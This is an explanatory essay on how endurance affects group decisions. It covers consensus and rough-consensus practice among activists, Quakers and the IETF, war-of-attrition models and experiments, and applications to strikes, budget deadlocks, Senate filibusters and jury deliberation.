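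Joining those friends takes time. Someone with a full-time job cannot attend every meeting and also keep up the personal relationships that give a person influence. Freeman called formal decision-making structures "a boon to the overworked person" because an established process lets people take part without being there constantly. Freeman was criticizing the lack of rules rather than consensus itself, so a consensus group with clear procedures could accept most of the argument.

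The political scientist Jane Mansbridge raised a different problem in *Beyond Adversary Democracy* (1980), which compares a Vermont town meeting with a crisis centre whose staff decided by consensus. Mansbridge found that although every adult in the town could come and vote, some kept quiet or stayed at home because they feared open conflict or looking foolish. At the crisis centre, consensus worked well when the staff wanted the same things. When their interests conflicted, seeking agreement could hide the conflict, and those who stood to lose might not notice it or might feel unable to say so. Mansbridge thought groups should recognise such conflicts and protect each side's interests, for instance by voting, instead of talking until the disagreement seemed to have gone.

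Socialist Worker also favours majority rule for practical reasons, arguing that few strikes would ever begin if every worker had to agree to them. It says consensus drives out people who "can't afford to stay in endless meetings", leaving decisions to an informal leadership that nobody can hold to account. Under majority rule, the losers have to abide by the decision but need not pretend to have changed their minds, which is an advantage if the worry is false agreement. But majority votes also favour whoever is still in the room, as the arithmetic above shows, so majority rule does not solve the problem of endless meetings unless the meetings are also made shorter.

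The Clamshell Alliance, which campaigned against a nuclear power plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, ran into trouble when it had too little time to reach consensus. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people at one of its occupations of the site. The next year, state officials offered the alliance a legal rally there instead of another occupation. Its coordinating committee accepted without a full round of consensus in the local groups, and many members felt that a few people had overridden them. The alliance split soon afterwards. When a deadline arrives before a slow process has finished, a small group can still end up making the decision.

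Foale's complaint is that the conditions for consensus are hardly ever present. Activist groups often have no agreed purpose, no training and little trust, and their members differ greatly in how much money and time they can spare. Foale also quotes a 1944 American intelligence manual on how to sabotage an organisation, which recommends long speeches, haggling over wording and reopening matters that the last meeting settled. The advice sounds familiar to anyone who has sat through such meetings, Foale suggests. (Foale allows for having been unlucky, and still likes consensus among people who know and trust one another.)

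### Quakers, facilitators and shorter meetings

Quaker practice answers some of these criticisms because it does not treat consensus as a vote that everyone must win. A clerk listens for the sense of the meeting and proposes a written minute that expresses it. By custom, people do not speak a second time until others have had a chance, so repeating a point gives no advantage. The stated goal is "unity, not unanimity", and a member who disagrees may stand aside. The clerk can also judge that someone is objecting out of self-interest. If the meeting does not reach unity, it can postpone the matter.

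Postponing a decision removes the pressure to settle it the same night, but the delay can still harm people. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, presented their Quaker meeting with a written protest against slavery. The Quakers' regional body, the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, did not tell local meetings to expel members who refused to free the people they enslaved until 1776. Members lost little by waiting for unity, while enslaved people lost the most and had no say in the meeting.

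Secular activists have added roles and rules. Polletta calls their practice "profoundly new" compared with that of the 1960s. She reports that many took Freeman's criticism seriously, and that they are much more comfortable with rules than activists were then. A trained facilitator makes sure that quieter members get a turn, and a "vibes-watcher" looks out for intimidation or rising tempers. In a large protest, people work in small affinity groups, each of which sends one speaker to a spokescouncil so that everyone else can sleep.

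Some organisations also use consensus less often. Feminist groups have reserved it for critical questions, or have voted by majority after informally consulting all members. Other organisations switch to a majority or supermajority vote if they can neither agree nor wait. This stops a blocker from outwaiting the group, but it gives a faction that expects to win the vote a reason to refuse every compromise until then. The World Social Forum, an international gathering of activists, avoids the problem by barring participants from adopting unified positions. Critics say this prevents it from organising a common challenge to the policies it opposes.

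The roles that Polletta describes plausibly help, especially the spokescouncil, which reduces the number of people who have to stay. But researchers would have to test whether a facilitator makes silent members more likely to speak at the end of a six-hour meeting. The case for it rests mostly on activists' experience.

Better evidence about how long the meetings last comes from a 2016 study by the sociologist Darcy Leach in *The Sociological Quarterly*. It covered twelve German groups, half from the militant left-wing "autonomous" movement and half from the nonviolence movement. Leach used 62 interviews to find out how long each group took to reach a typical decision, and which kinds of decision were easiest and hardest. Most decisions took less than two hours. Members of several groups said the quickest took between one and ten minutes.

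Members might flatter their group by remembering its meetings as short, so Leach used the longest estimate anyone gave. A group might also decide quickly by silencing dissent, so Leach included a measure of how inclusive each group was. The study still depends on people's memories, since watching twelve groups at once would have taken a large team. It does not measure the quality of the decisions, and the interviews were probably less likely to reach people who had left because the meetings were too long.

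That is good evidence that consensus is not always slow, but weaker evidence against the claim that endurance decides the hard cases. A group that settles most matters in an hour may still settle its worst dispute at three in the morning, and that dispute may matter more than all the others combined.

### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has thought harder than most organisations about objectors who give up. Anyone can take part in its working groups, mostly by email, and there is no membership list for counting votes. Its motto, from a 1992 talk by the computer scientist Dave Clark, rejects "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code".

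Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014) explains what "rough consensus" is supposed to mean. The IETF does not require everyone to agree, because one person could then stop the work by repeating "No!" The group has to address every objection but does not have to accommodate it. The document is guidance and does not change the IETF's formal rules.

Suppose an engineer objects that protocol X is more complicated than protocol Y. The others agree, but reply that they already have working code similar to X and that Y is untested. The engineer is still unhappy, but if the chair finds that the group has truly considered the point and judged the trade-off worth making, the chair can declare rough consensus and give the engineer the reasons. The engineer can appeal. The chair may not dismiss the objection just because many people say it is invalid, since that would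 be a vote.

Resnick applies the same test to people who stop objecting. Some members of a minority may still think a proposal is deeply flawed but "don't have the energy to argue against it", and tell the others to do what they want. A chair could mistake this for agreement. Resnick says that these people have "capitulated" and that their objection remains open, so the group has to answer it even if they no longer wish to discuss it. Resnick also rejects "horse-trading", in which two people each drop a valid objection to the other's proposal, because it leaves both problems unsolved.

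Under Resnick's rule, a holdout's surrender doesn't end the deliberation as it would in a jury room, so the majority gains nothing by wearing someone down. Persistence doesn't help the objector either. If the same person keeps making the same point after the group has answered it, the chair can ask whether anyone has a different objection and, if not, move on. Under an older IETF rule, chairs already weren't supposed to judge the dominant view by "volume or persistence".

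Under the rule, a group has not reached even rough consensus if a hundred people support a protocol but nobody answers five others who warn that it will congest the network. Resnick also gives the opposite example. A handful of experts consider and reject an engineer's favourite algorithm, and the engineer then recruits a hundred colleagues, some perhaps from sales and marketing, to email their support. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. Resnick argues that the original decision can stand, although the objectors outnumber its supporters by twenty to one.

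Resnick also notes that "Is everyone OK with choice A?" invites people to mention anything they dislike, while "Can anyone not live with choice A?" is more likely to bring out only serious problems. The chair should then ask for the reasons. IETF chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an option, which shows roughly where a room stands without a count. Resnick wants hums to start a discussion, because a loud hum for the popular side may discourage someone with an essential concern from raising it. Asking what people can live with is also risky when they are tired, because they may accept an option despite serious objections.

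All this makes the chair's job hard, because the chair has to understand the objection and decide whether the group has really answered it. Chairs also get tired, and may share the majority's wish to finish. Resnick concedes that the hundred-email case would be very hard to judge and even harder to review on appeal. The idea also suits engineering better than some other subjects. A group can test whether a protocol congests a network, but it is much harder to tell when the group has answered an objection that a co-operative should not make money from housing.

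In 2013, an IETF reviewer objected that the draft of RFC 7282 offered "fundamental enhancements" to existing practice while presenting them as clarifications. Resnick acknowledges that it departs from some earlier descriptions, and complains that chairs increasingly treat hums as votes. The RFC is therefore better evidence of the standards a careful group can set for itself than of what working groups do. Resnick credits *Beyond Majority Rule*, Michael Sheeran's 1983 book on Quaker decision-making, with inspiring some of its ideas.

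### Overtime between governments

Governments also often negotiate by consensus, and their delegates have limited time before they must fly home. The parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity have never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance, so a few determined governments can delay decisions. Their sixteenth conference, in Cali, Colombia, was due to end on 1 November 2024 but did not finish its work until February 2025.

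When the closing session began, delegates still had not agreed on how to pay for protecting nature, one of the hardest questions. Many developing countries wanted a new fund, which richer ones opposed. The session ran through the night, and delegates began leaving for the airport. Those from poorer countries often came in small teams and could not easily pay for new tickets, so they had the least choice about leaving. By Saturday morning too few countries remained for a quorum, and Susana Muhamad, the Colombian minister who was presiding, suspended the meeting.

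SNCC could keep making decisions after most people had left a meeting, but the convention requires two-thirds of its members to be present for any decision. The quorum protected absent delegates from a deal they had not seen, but they still faced a delay that suited governments in no hurry to pay. When the countries met again in Rome, they agreed late on the last night on a plan to raise the money, and left the question of a permanent fund for later.

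## The war of attrition

In Cali, each side could wait for the other to give way, but waiting cost the poorer governments more. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Delay hurts both sides, and the one that holds out longer wins. Neither side can persuade the other in this model, so it describes a jury room poorly, but it is useful for studying what endurance can do alone.

### Two sides and one prize

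The biologist Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, developed the war of attrition model for contests in which two animals display at each other, without fighting, until one leaves. The winner gets the territory or the higher place in the pecking order. Both lose the same time and energy because the contest ends for both at once.

Suppose that winning is worth *V* to each side and that each hour of waiting costs each side *c*. A side that gives up gets nothing and does not recover what it has spent. If *V* is £10 and *c* is £1, how long should a side be willing to wait?

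The moment of giving up has to be unpredictable, because no fixed time works if everyone follows it. If everyone gave up after three hours, a person willing to stay one minute longer would win every time. If everyone stayed for six hours, each would win half the time, gaining £5 on average but paying £6, so it would be better to leave at once. The model therefore describes the moment of giving up with a concession rate.

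Let the other side's concession rate be *λ*. If you wait for a short time *dt*, you pay *c* × *dt* and have a chance *λ* × *dt* of winning *V*. When *λV* is greater than *c*, you should keep waiting, and when it is smaller, you should leave now. Both sides are willing to stay, and also willing to leave, only if the two are equal:

*λ* = *c*/*V*.

Maynard Smith showed that this behaviour is stable, meaning that if everyone in a population follows it, nobody does better by following another rule.

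In the example, each side gives in at a rate of 0.1 an hour. Either side can end the contest, so it ends at a rate of 0.2 an hour and lasts five hours on average. Each side therefore spends an average of £5, and together they spend £10, the full value of the prize. About one contest in seven lasts more than ten hours, and in those each side spends more than it could win. Even then, neither has a new reason to leave, because the money already spent can't be recovered and another hour still costs £1 for the same chance of winning £10.

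Neither side gains anything on average, because each wins £10 half the time and pays an average of £5. This looked absurd to Maynard Smith at first, because animals that spent all the energy in their food on contests over food would starve. His answer was that *V* is the advantage of winning over losing, such as avoiding the effort of finding another meal, rather than the whole value of the food. Likewise, two factions in a committee waste only the difference between getting their way and not getting it, although that can be a lot.

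A lower delay cost makes the contest longer, but not cheaper:

| Cost per hour to each side | Concession rate per hour | Average length | Total spent by both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 0.1 | 5 hours | £10 |
| £0.10 | 0.01 | 50 hours | £10 |
| £0.01 | 0.001 | 500 hours | £10 |
| Nothing | 0 | No end | Nothing |

If waiting costs nothing, nobody has a reason to concede, because the other side might still give in. The last row does not continue the pattern above it. With any positive cost, however small, the contest is certain to end and consumes the whole prize on average. With no cost, it need not end at all. (The cost is truly zero only if the two sides also lose nothing by going without a decision.)

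The sides cannot shorten the contest by announcing how long they will stay, because if the side with the lower figure had to leave, everyone would announce that they would stay for ever. Maynard Smith concluded that animals should display with the same intensity however long they intend to continue. He cited a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, which found no consistent difference between eventual winners and losers until close to the end.

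People who could make binding agreements would toss a coin instead of fighting. Animals can do nearly as well with a convention, such as that whoever arrived second leaves. Maynard Smith showed that such a rule can be stable even if arriving first gives no advantage in a long contest. If the first arrival is willing to hold out longer than the prize is worth, the second has no reason to begin. The opposite rule, that the first arrival leaves, would be just as stable. A committee in which new members always gave way to old ones would save time the same way, though the old members would be no more likely to be right.

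### The costlier side wins

When waiting costs one side more than the other, the model has the odd result that the side with the higher cost wins more often. Suppose that each hour costs one side £2 and the other £1, that both know this, and that the prize is still worth £10 to each. Each side must concede at a rate that keeps the other willing to wait. The side that pays £2 will wait only if its opponent concedes at a rate of 0.2 an hour, while the side that pays £1 needs a rate of only 0.1. The side with the higher cost therefore concedes at half its opponent's rate and wins two contests out of three.

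By this reasoning, the juror Johnny Galvan, who badly needed to look for work, would have been likely to outlast jurors who could afford to stay. In this form, the model is probably wrong about most people. It assumes that the side that loses more by waiting stays in the contest, which it would do only if it expected the other side to leave soon.

In a second equilibrium, the weaker side expects to lose and leaves at once. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, take this to be the outcome when both sides know the costs, since the weaker one may as well avoid them. That is sensible, but the reverse is also an equilibrium. If the stronger side somehow expects the weaker one never to leave, it does best to give in immediately.

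Most applied work solves the problem by assuming that each side knows its own delay cost but not the other's. A side with a low cost then waits longer than a side with a high cost, so each side learns about the other's cost as time passes. Geraghty and Wiseman (2007), in *Wage Strikes in 1880s America*, note that raising one side's cost makes that side more likely to lose under this assumption, but more likely to win when both costs are known.

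### Opponents who might never give in

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) assume that each side might be committed, meaning that it always demands a fixed share of the prize and rejects anything less. A side that isn't committed is flexible, but can pretend to be committed.

Pretending to be committed is worthwhile because a person who shows any flexibility loses. Their opponent, who might still be committed, then has every reason to hold out. Abreu and Gul proved that when both sides can make offers often enough, in whatever order, a flexible person effectively has only two choices at any moment: keep pretending or accept the other side's demand. Bargaining therefore becomes a war of attrition, in which the outcome depends as much on the pretence as on what each side loses by waiting.

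Suppose that Ann and Ben are dividing a sum of money, and each demands three-quarters of it. Each has a 1% chance of being committed. Both discount the future, so money is worth less to them the later it comes. Ann's discount rate is 1 a month, so a share she gets in a month is worth 37% of the same share today. Ben's rate is 2 a month, so for him it is worth 14%.

Whoever gives in gets a quarter of the money and the winner gets three-quarters, a difference of half the total. While Ann waits, she loses 1 × 0.25 a month through discounting and gains 0.5 times Ben's concession rate. These balance if Ben gives in at a rate of 0.5 a month. Ben loses 2 × 0.25 a month, so Ann has to give in at a rate of 1 a month.

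As in the basic model, the more patient person gives in faster, but here the contest has to end. Only a flexible person ever concedes, so the longer Ann holds out, the likelier it is that she is committed. The chance that she has not yet given in falls as e^(−*t*), where *t* is the time in months. After 4.6 months it reaches 1%, the initial chance that she is committed, so if she were flexible she would have conceded by then. Ben gives in at half the rate, so he would take 9.2 months to reach the same point.

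That mismatch cannot hold. If Ann were certain to be committed after 4.6 months, a flexible Ben would concede then. Ann would foresee this and refuse to concede just before, but Ben was willing to wait only because she might concede. Both must therefore become certain to be committed at the same time. Ben would otherwise reach that point later than Ann, so a flexible Ben must concede with some probability at the very start.

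Let *q* be the probability that Ben gives in at once. The chance that he is still holding out at 4.6 months has to be 1%, so

(1 − *q*) × e^(−0.5 × 4.6) = 0.01.

The exponential term is 0.1, so 1 − *q* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.9. Ben, the less patient side, therefore gives in before the contest begins nine times out of ten. Including the cases in which he gives in later, he concedes about 93% of the time. Both sides are committed, and so never agree, in only one contest in 10,000.

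A flexible Ann can expect 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70% of the money, and a flexible Ben 25%. Delay destroys the other 5%. If they were equally patient, neither would concede at the start, each would expect 25%, and delay would destroy half of the money. Delay therefore wastes the most when the two sides are evenly matched, which is also when an onlooker would find it hardest to say who should give way.

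When both sides make the same demand and have the same chance *z* of being committed, the same steps give a general formula. If the less patient side's discount rate is *k* times the other's, it gives in at once with probability

*q* = 1 − *z*^(1 − 1/*k*).

| Less patient side's discount rate, as a multiple of the other's | *z* = 10% | *z* = 1% | *z* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
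| 2 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

The rarer committed people are, the more a small difference in patience matters. This is because the rarer they are, the longer two people who are only pretending to be committed have to keep up the act before either can be sure that the other is truly committed, and the less patient one can see from the start that he will do worse.

Differences in reputation and in greed also matter. If Ann and Ben are equally patient, but Ann has a 1% chance of being committed and Ben only 0.1%, Ben again gives in at once with probability 0.9. Being thought ten times as likely to be immovable therefore has the same effect here as being twice as patient. If instead both have a 1% chance, and Ben demands 90% of the money while Ann demands 75%, Ben gives in at once about 94% of the time. Ann gains little by accepting Ben's greedy demand, so she will wait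 even if he is less likely to concede soon. Ben therefore concedes more slowly after the start, and has to concede with a higher probability at the start.

Abreu and Gul also showed that when each side can choose among many possible demands, delay disappears as the chance of commitment shrinks to zero, and the two sides divide the money in inverse proportion to their discount rates. Ann would get two-thirds and Ben one-third.

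The committed types in the model are very simple. Abreu and Gul give an example of a stubborn type who would secretly accept four-fifths of what they demand, in which case the order of offers could matter again. The players also have no reasons for their demands, and they don't learn from a refusal whether a demand is fair, as a juror might learn something from a holdout. A flexible opponent gives way after a calculation and privately thinks no better of the demand, whereas committed minorities in the opinion models win because other people copy them.

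### Speeding up time and making delay free

The formula contains the ratio of the two discount rates but not the rates themselves. Suppose Ann and Ben both become a thousand times more patient. Their concession rates fall by a factor of a thousand, and the time by which all flexible people have given in moves from 4.6 months to about 383 years. The exponent in the equation for *q* is a rate multiplied by a time, so it is unchanged, and Ben still gives in at once with probability 0.9. If both instead live through a thousand months in one month on the clock, and discount by the time they experience, this probability is also unchanged and the contest takes a thousandth of the clock time.

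Speeding up only Ann or only Ben changes their relative strength. If they start out equally patient and Ben then experiences two months for every one that Ann does, his discount rate per calendar month doubles and he becomes the weaker side.

If neither side loses anything by waiting, the ratio in the formula is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A flexible Ann would still rather end up with a quarter of the money than with nothing, so she would want to give in eventually, but only after any flexible Ben had done so. A flexible Ben would likewise want to wait for her. Without a deadline there is always a later time to give in, so neither has a best time to do it and the model makes no prediction.

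The outcome between two almost perfectly patient people therefore depends on how impatient they are relative to each other. If Ann and Ben both approach perfect patience but Ben is always twice as impatient as Ann, he gives in at once 90% of the time, however patient they become. If they are always equally patient, neither has an advantage and they waste half of the money at every level of patience. Assuming that both have unlimited patience is thus not enough to determine the outcome.

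### Contests in the laboratory

People in experiments behave roughly as the theory with private costs predicts, though they may quit too soon. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, had 282 people compete in pairs for a prize of 100 points. Each person knew their own cost per second and the range from which the computer had drawn the other's. In most sessions, they watched the seconds and their own cost rise on a screen until one of them lost by pressing a button to stop.

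Participants with higher costs gave up sooner, as predicted, but spending in these live contests fell about 21% short of the prediction. The shortfall was about 11% when participants entered their limit beforehand and the computer settled the contest at once. Watching the cost rise may have made people give up earlier, though that comparison is based on a few sessions. Participants who faced a new opponent every round also quit early, so pairs were probably not colluding to limit their spending. Risk aversion could explain some of the shortfall, since a cautious person should quit earlier.

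In most similar experiments, where everyone commits to a bid and pays it whether or not they win, people spend more than the theory predicts. Hörisch and Kirchkamp expected the same in wars of attrition but did not find it. Their result suggests that people can leave a deadlock, at least in contests that last seconds.

Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2013), in *War of Attrition*, found a closer match to theory in 3,800 contests. Participants played firms in a market too small for two, each deciding when to leave. The less efficient firm tended to leave first, and exit times were surprisingly close to those predicted. Whether the experimenters described the stakes as gains or losses made little difference.

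Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer also tested Abreu and Gul's theory in the laboratory. In *Bargaining and reputation*, they built obstinate bargainers into an experiment and found that the other participants imitated them, as the theory says flexible people should. But not everyone tried to look tough, and some seem to have opened with accommodating demands. None of these experiments involved tired people or people who thought they were in the right, so they test the calculation in the theory but little of what happens on a jury.

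### Strikes

On 23 June 1884, nearly 1,800 coal miners in Ohio's Hocking Valley went on strike against a wage cut. The owners did nothing for two weeks, expecting the miners to submit. The strike lasted almost ten months, until the miners accepted the owners' terms. Geraghty and Wiseman open their study with this strike because each side had misjudged how long the other could last, as the theory with private costs requires.

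Geraghty and Wiseman tested the theory on 1,108 American wage strikes between 1881 and 1886. A strike costs workers more when they give up a higher wage or when there are few other jobs nearby, and less in warm weather. It costs a firm more when its output is valuable and when most of its employees are on strike. They estimated how each of these factors affected the workers' chance of winning, and every estimate had the predicted sign. The side with lower costs of waiting tended to win, which is evidence for the version of the theory with private costs and against the odd result in which the side with higher costs wins.

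Strikes also lasted longer when the two sides were evenly matched and when more money was at stake. The first finding fits the example of Ann and Ben, in which equal patience led to the longest and most wasteful contests.

The data have some serious gaps. Government records gave only the wages that workers received before and after a strike, so Geraghty and Wiseman could measure the prize only in strikes that won a raise or failed to stop a cut. They dropped almost half of the wage strikes and corrected for the imbalance. They often had no figures for the firm itself and used averages for its industry and area. They also assumed that a firm with a lot of machinery per worker could hold out more easily. They acknowledge that if idle machinery instead makes a strike more expensive, that part of the evidence counts against the theory.

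Newspaper reports from the time, unlike the statistics, show that both sides avoided offering a compromise because it suggested they could not last. In 1883 a Pittsburgh mine owner claimed to be glad of a chance to shut the mines and told a reporter, "So let the miners go it". The miners said they were doing splendidly and that the owners were desperate. When a union representative in New Haven did ask about a compromise with a brass foundry in 1886, the manufacturers' association insisted on unconditional surrender, and the strikers gave up the same day.

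Fewer than 9% of strikes between 1881 and 1885 ended in compromise, compared with 36% between 1938 and 1941. Geraghty and Wiseman think that the early strikes became wars of attrition because employers and workers did not trust each other to keep agreements, had no impartial arbitrator and were fighting over thin profits. As profits grew and both sides saw what the strikes cost, compromise became more common. If they are right, wars of attrition came from particular conditions and were not the natural way for two sides to settle a disagreement.

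Economists also explain strikes with two rival theories, screening and signalling. In a screening model, only the firm knows its profits, and the union lowers its demand as the strike goes on because only a firm with low profits would accept a long one. In a signalling model, the side with private information delays agreement to prove its position. Kennan and Wilson (1989), in *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data*, worked out what these theories and the war of attrition each imply about how often strikes happen, how long they last and what wages follow, and compared the predictions with Canadian and American data.

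One calculation from the 1880s data counts against the screening model. Each extra day of striking lowered the final daily wage by less than 0.14 cents, so the average firm would have needed more than sixteen months of lower wages to make up for one day's lost output. A firm that knew this would have settled at once, unless it expected the workers to give in completely.

The pattern may not hold for every dispute. *What Did Unions Do*, a study of Canadian strikes between 1901 and 1914, found that the best model depended on what the strike was about. Elements of a war of attrition helped explain how long strikes lasted when several issues were in dispute.

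### Budgets and filibusters

Governments sometimes run large deficits for years even though every party agrees that something has to change. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, explained this as a war of attrition over who should pay. Two groups can each veto a reform, and one of them must bear more than half of the new taxes. Each waits for the other to accept the larger share, while debt and inflation grow. If they agreed to split the taxes equally, neither would gain by waiting.

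Alesina and colleagues tested the war of attrition model on a large sample of countries from 1960 to 2003. They counted a country as in crisis when its deficit was above 4.75% of national income, as it was in a quarter of the observations. In the following year, deficits in crisis countries fell by about 1.5 percentage points more than in others, and by a further 1.9 points where voters elected a president directly. Governments with a majority in the legislature also cut deficits more, and reform was more likely just after an election. These results fit a contest in which one side has become strong enough to impose its terms.

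The results fit other explanations nearly as well. An unusually large deficit tends to shrink the next year even without bold reform, and a government that faces fewer vetoes can pass any difficult law more easily, whether or not its opponents are trying to outlast it. Alesina and colleagues warn that cause and effect are hard to separate here.

The version of the model with private costs predicts that time alone should make agreement more likely, because waiting shows who is weaker. Hamann and Prati (2002), reviewed by Alesina and colleagues, found that in countries with inflation above 40% a year, the chance of ending it did not rise with time. One reason may be that people adapt. If wages and contracts rise automatically with prices, inflation hurts less and both sides can wait longer. Foreign aid can have the same effect by making the stalemate easier to live with. Maynard Smith's original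 model, however, predicts a constant chance of ending, so the finding counts against the version with private costs more than against the war of attrition as a whole.

The filibuster in the United States Senate, where members can delay a vote by prolonging debate, once depended on physical endurance. In 1957 Strom Thurmond spoke against a civil rights bill for more than 24 hours, but the Senate passed it soon after he finished. A group could hold out more effectively. In 1960 the majority leader, Lyndon Johnson, kept the Senate in session round the clock to wear down eighteen Southern senators who were blocking another civil rights bill. The Southerners took turns speaking, so most of them could sleep. Because they could demand at any hour that a majority of the Senate be present, the bill's supporters had to stay close by, sleeping on camp beds. Delay was therefore harder on the supporters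 than on the senators they were trying to exhaust. The round-the-clock sessions stopped after about a week, and the law that passed that spring was weak.

Supporters of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 won by votes rather than by outlasting their opponents. After months of delay, they won the two-thirds majority needed to end debate, by 71 to 29. The political scientist Gregory Koger argues that the Senate gave up contests of endurance because its members' time had become too valuable.

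In the early 1970s the Senate began to set a blocked bill aside and carry on with other business, so a filibuster no longer used up the majority's time. Objectors also no longer had to hold the floor, so filibustering took almost no effort and became much more common. In 1975 the Senate lowered the threshold for ending debate on most matters to sixty votes, and whether a bill passed came to depend on finding sixty senators rather than on which side could hold out longer.

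## When holding out carries information

The best case for letting endurance count is that anyone can claim to be certain or to care deeply, but someone who refuses to agree when refusing means giving something up is more likely to mean it. A senator who slept on a camp bed for a week in 1960 to get a civil rights bill passed was showing colleagues how much the bill mattered. A senator who only has to threaten a filibuster gives up almost nothing, so colleagues learn less from the threat. Holding out may show how strong someone's evidence is or how much they care about the outcome, and economists have modelled both.

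### Two jurors who noticed different things

*A Conversational War of Attrition* (Meyer-ter-Vehn, Smith and Bognar, 2017) models a jury of two, Lones and Moritz, who sat through the same trial but noticed different things. If what Lones noticed favours guilt by 4 to 1, and what Moritz noticed favours innocence by 2 to 1, then together their evidence favours guilt by 2 to 1. The jurors cannot compare these figures, because a sense that a witness was lying is hard to put into numbers. In the model, each juror can only keep arguing for a verdict.

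They also weigh mistakes differently. Lones is a hawk, who minds acquitting a guilty person more, and Moritz is a dove, who minds convicting an innocent one more. If *β* is the size of the bias, Lones loses 1 + *β* from a wrongful acquittal and 1 − *β* from a wrongful conviction. For Moritz the two losses are swapped. With a bias of 0.2 each, Lones wants to convict if the chance of guilt is above 40%, and Moritz only if it is above 60%. Enough evidence would persuade either of them. But if the chance of guilt given all their evidence is between 40% and 60%, they would disagree even if they could share everything.

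Two jurors, Lones and Moritz, take turns proposing one of two verdicts, with Lones going first. They stop when two proposals in a row match, and each round leaves both slightly worse off. In equilibrium, each juror has a threshold that rises as the debate goes on, and he gives in once it passes the strength of his evidence. Jurors with weak evidence give in first, because they are less sure of being right and expect stronger opposition.

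Each refusal therefore gives the other juror information. Suppose Moritz would still be refusing in the fifth round only if his evidence favoured innocence by at least 6 to 1. Lones, whose evidence favours guilt by 4 to 1, can then work out that the chance of guilt is at most 40%. He has good reason to give in, although he has heard no new argument.

### Convinced or defeated

Whether a juror who gives in has been persuaded depends on what he hoped to gain by holding out. When Moritz refuses for another round, he wins if Lones's evidence is weak enough that Lones concedes next. If Moritz would be glad to win against any evidence that weak, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues call him *intransigent*. He is fighting to win, as in the ordinary war of attrition. When he finally quits, "he thinks the verdict is wrong, but simply throws in the towel".

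An *ambivalent* juror would rather lose than win against the strongest opponent who is about to concede, even though losing means waiting another round. With a bias *β* of 0.2 and a cost *κ* of 0.05 a round, Moritz is ambivalent if that opponent's evidence is more than 1.67 times as strong as his own, measured in odds. (The general threshold is (1 + *β* + *κ*)/(1 − *β* − *κ*).) He debates partly to find out whether he is wrong, and when he gives in, he agrees with the verdict.

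The burden of another round determines how many opponents concede at a time. If the burden is heavy, Moritz will hold out only if Lones is fairly likely to concede next. A wide range of opponents must then be about to give in, including some with strong evidence, whom Moritz would not want to beat. If the burden is almost zero, a tiny chance of winning is enough to keep him holding out. Only a narrow range of opponents then concedes each time, and Moritz would be happy to beat them all because none has much better evidence than he does.

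Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues proved that for any given biases above zero, an open-ended debate between sufficiently patient jurors becomes intransigent almost at once. In an open-ended debate, neither juror is bound to give in by a certain round. They add that long debates are therefore a sign of intransigence and short ones of ambivalence. When delay matters less to the jurors, they have more opportunity to persuade each other, but each is also more willing to wait for the other to give in.

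When rounds are very short and the jurors have equal biases and costs, both follow the same rule for when to concede, and the juror with weaker evidence concedes first. A juror about to concede therefore faces an opponent whose evidence is at least as strong as his own. If it is exactly as strong, the two sets of evidence cancel out and he gains only his bias, *β*, by winning. His opponent must concede at a rate equal to the cost of waiting divided by *β*. This is the war of attrition formula, with the bias as the prize.

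But even a patient juror learns something from the other's refusals to give in. Suppose each juror's private confidence in his verdict before they talk is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and Lones is 90% sure of guilt. He gives in once Moritz's refusals have shown that Moritz is at least 90% sure of innocence, which puts the chance of guilt at 32%. With a bias of 0.2, Lones wants to convict only if the chance of guilt is above 40%, so on balance he accepts the acquittal. But Moritz may be only slightly surer than Lones, and if they compared their evidence afterwards, Lones would still want to convict 37% of the time. With a bias of 0.5, he would want to convict at anything above 25%, so he would give in while still believing that acquittal was wrong.

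"Defeated" therefore describes a strongly biased juror better than a mildly biased one. Convinced jurors are not always right either. When jurors find each round of debate very burdensome, many opponents give in at once, so an ambivalent debate can end in a verdict that both jurors would reject if they could pool their evidence. Patient jurors mostly avoid this mistake. They distinguish more finely between strong and weak evidence, but they have longer debates and more resentful concessions.

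### What bias and patience do to mistakes

If Lones becomes more hawkish, he pushes harder for convictions, and fewer guilty people go free. Whether more innocent people are convicted depends on how Moritz responds. An ambivalent Moritz holds out longer, because he worries less about freeing the guilty now that Lones is guarding against it, and because he learns less from Lones's refusals. Late in such a debate, both kinds of mistake become less serious. An intransigent Moritz gives in sooner because he is less likely to win, and wrongful convictions become more serious.

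If both jurors are equally biased and their biases grow by the same amount, both kinds of mistake shrink. Older theories of communication, in which talk is free, predict the opposite because biased people shade what they say. Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues use their result to defend England's 1988 decision to stop lawyers from rejecting jurors without giving a reason, since such challenges remove opinionated people from juries. But the benefit depends on the biases being balanced and on jurors still being willing to change their minds given enough evidence. The paper is purely theoretical, so it cannot show that real jurors behave this way.

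In the model, jurors also have a reason to argue for a verdict they no longer believe in. Suppose Lones is 90% sure of guilt and has a bias of 0.2. Once Moritz's refusals show that he is at least 86% sure of innocence, Lones would acquit if the decision were his alone. But he keeps arguing for conviction until that figure reaches 90%, because conceding would end the case, while another round might reveal that Moritz's evidence was weak after all. Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues call this playing devil's advocate, and proved that it always happens when jurors are not too biased and delay matters little enough to them. Someone who is still refusing late in a debate may therefore already doubt their own position.

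Some outcomes in the model depend on things other than evidence. If one juror is expected never to give way, the other does best to concede at some round, whatever evidence he has noticed. That expectation cannot be sustained when the jurors are equally patient and only mildly biased, provided each treats an unexpected refusal as a sign of strong evidence rather than as a mistake. *The Order of Move in a Conversational War of Attrition*, a later computational study of the same model, found that changing who proposes first reverses the verdict for some combinations of evidence, and that going first is better in an open-ended debate.

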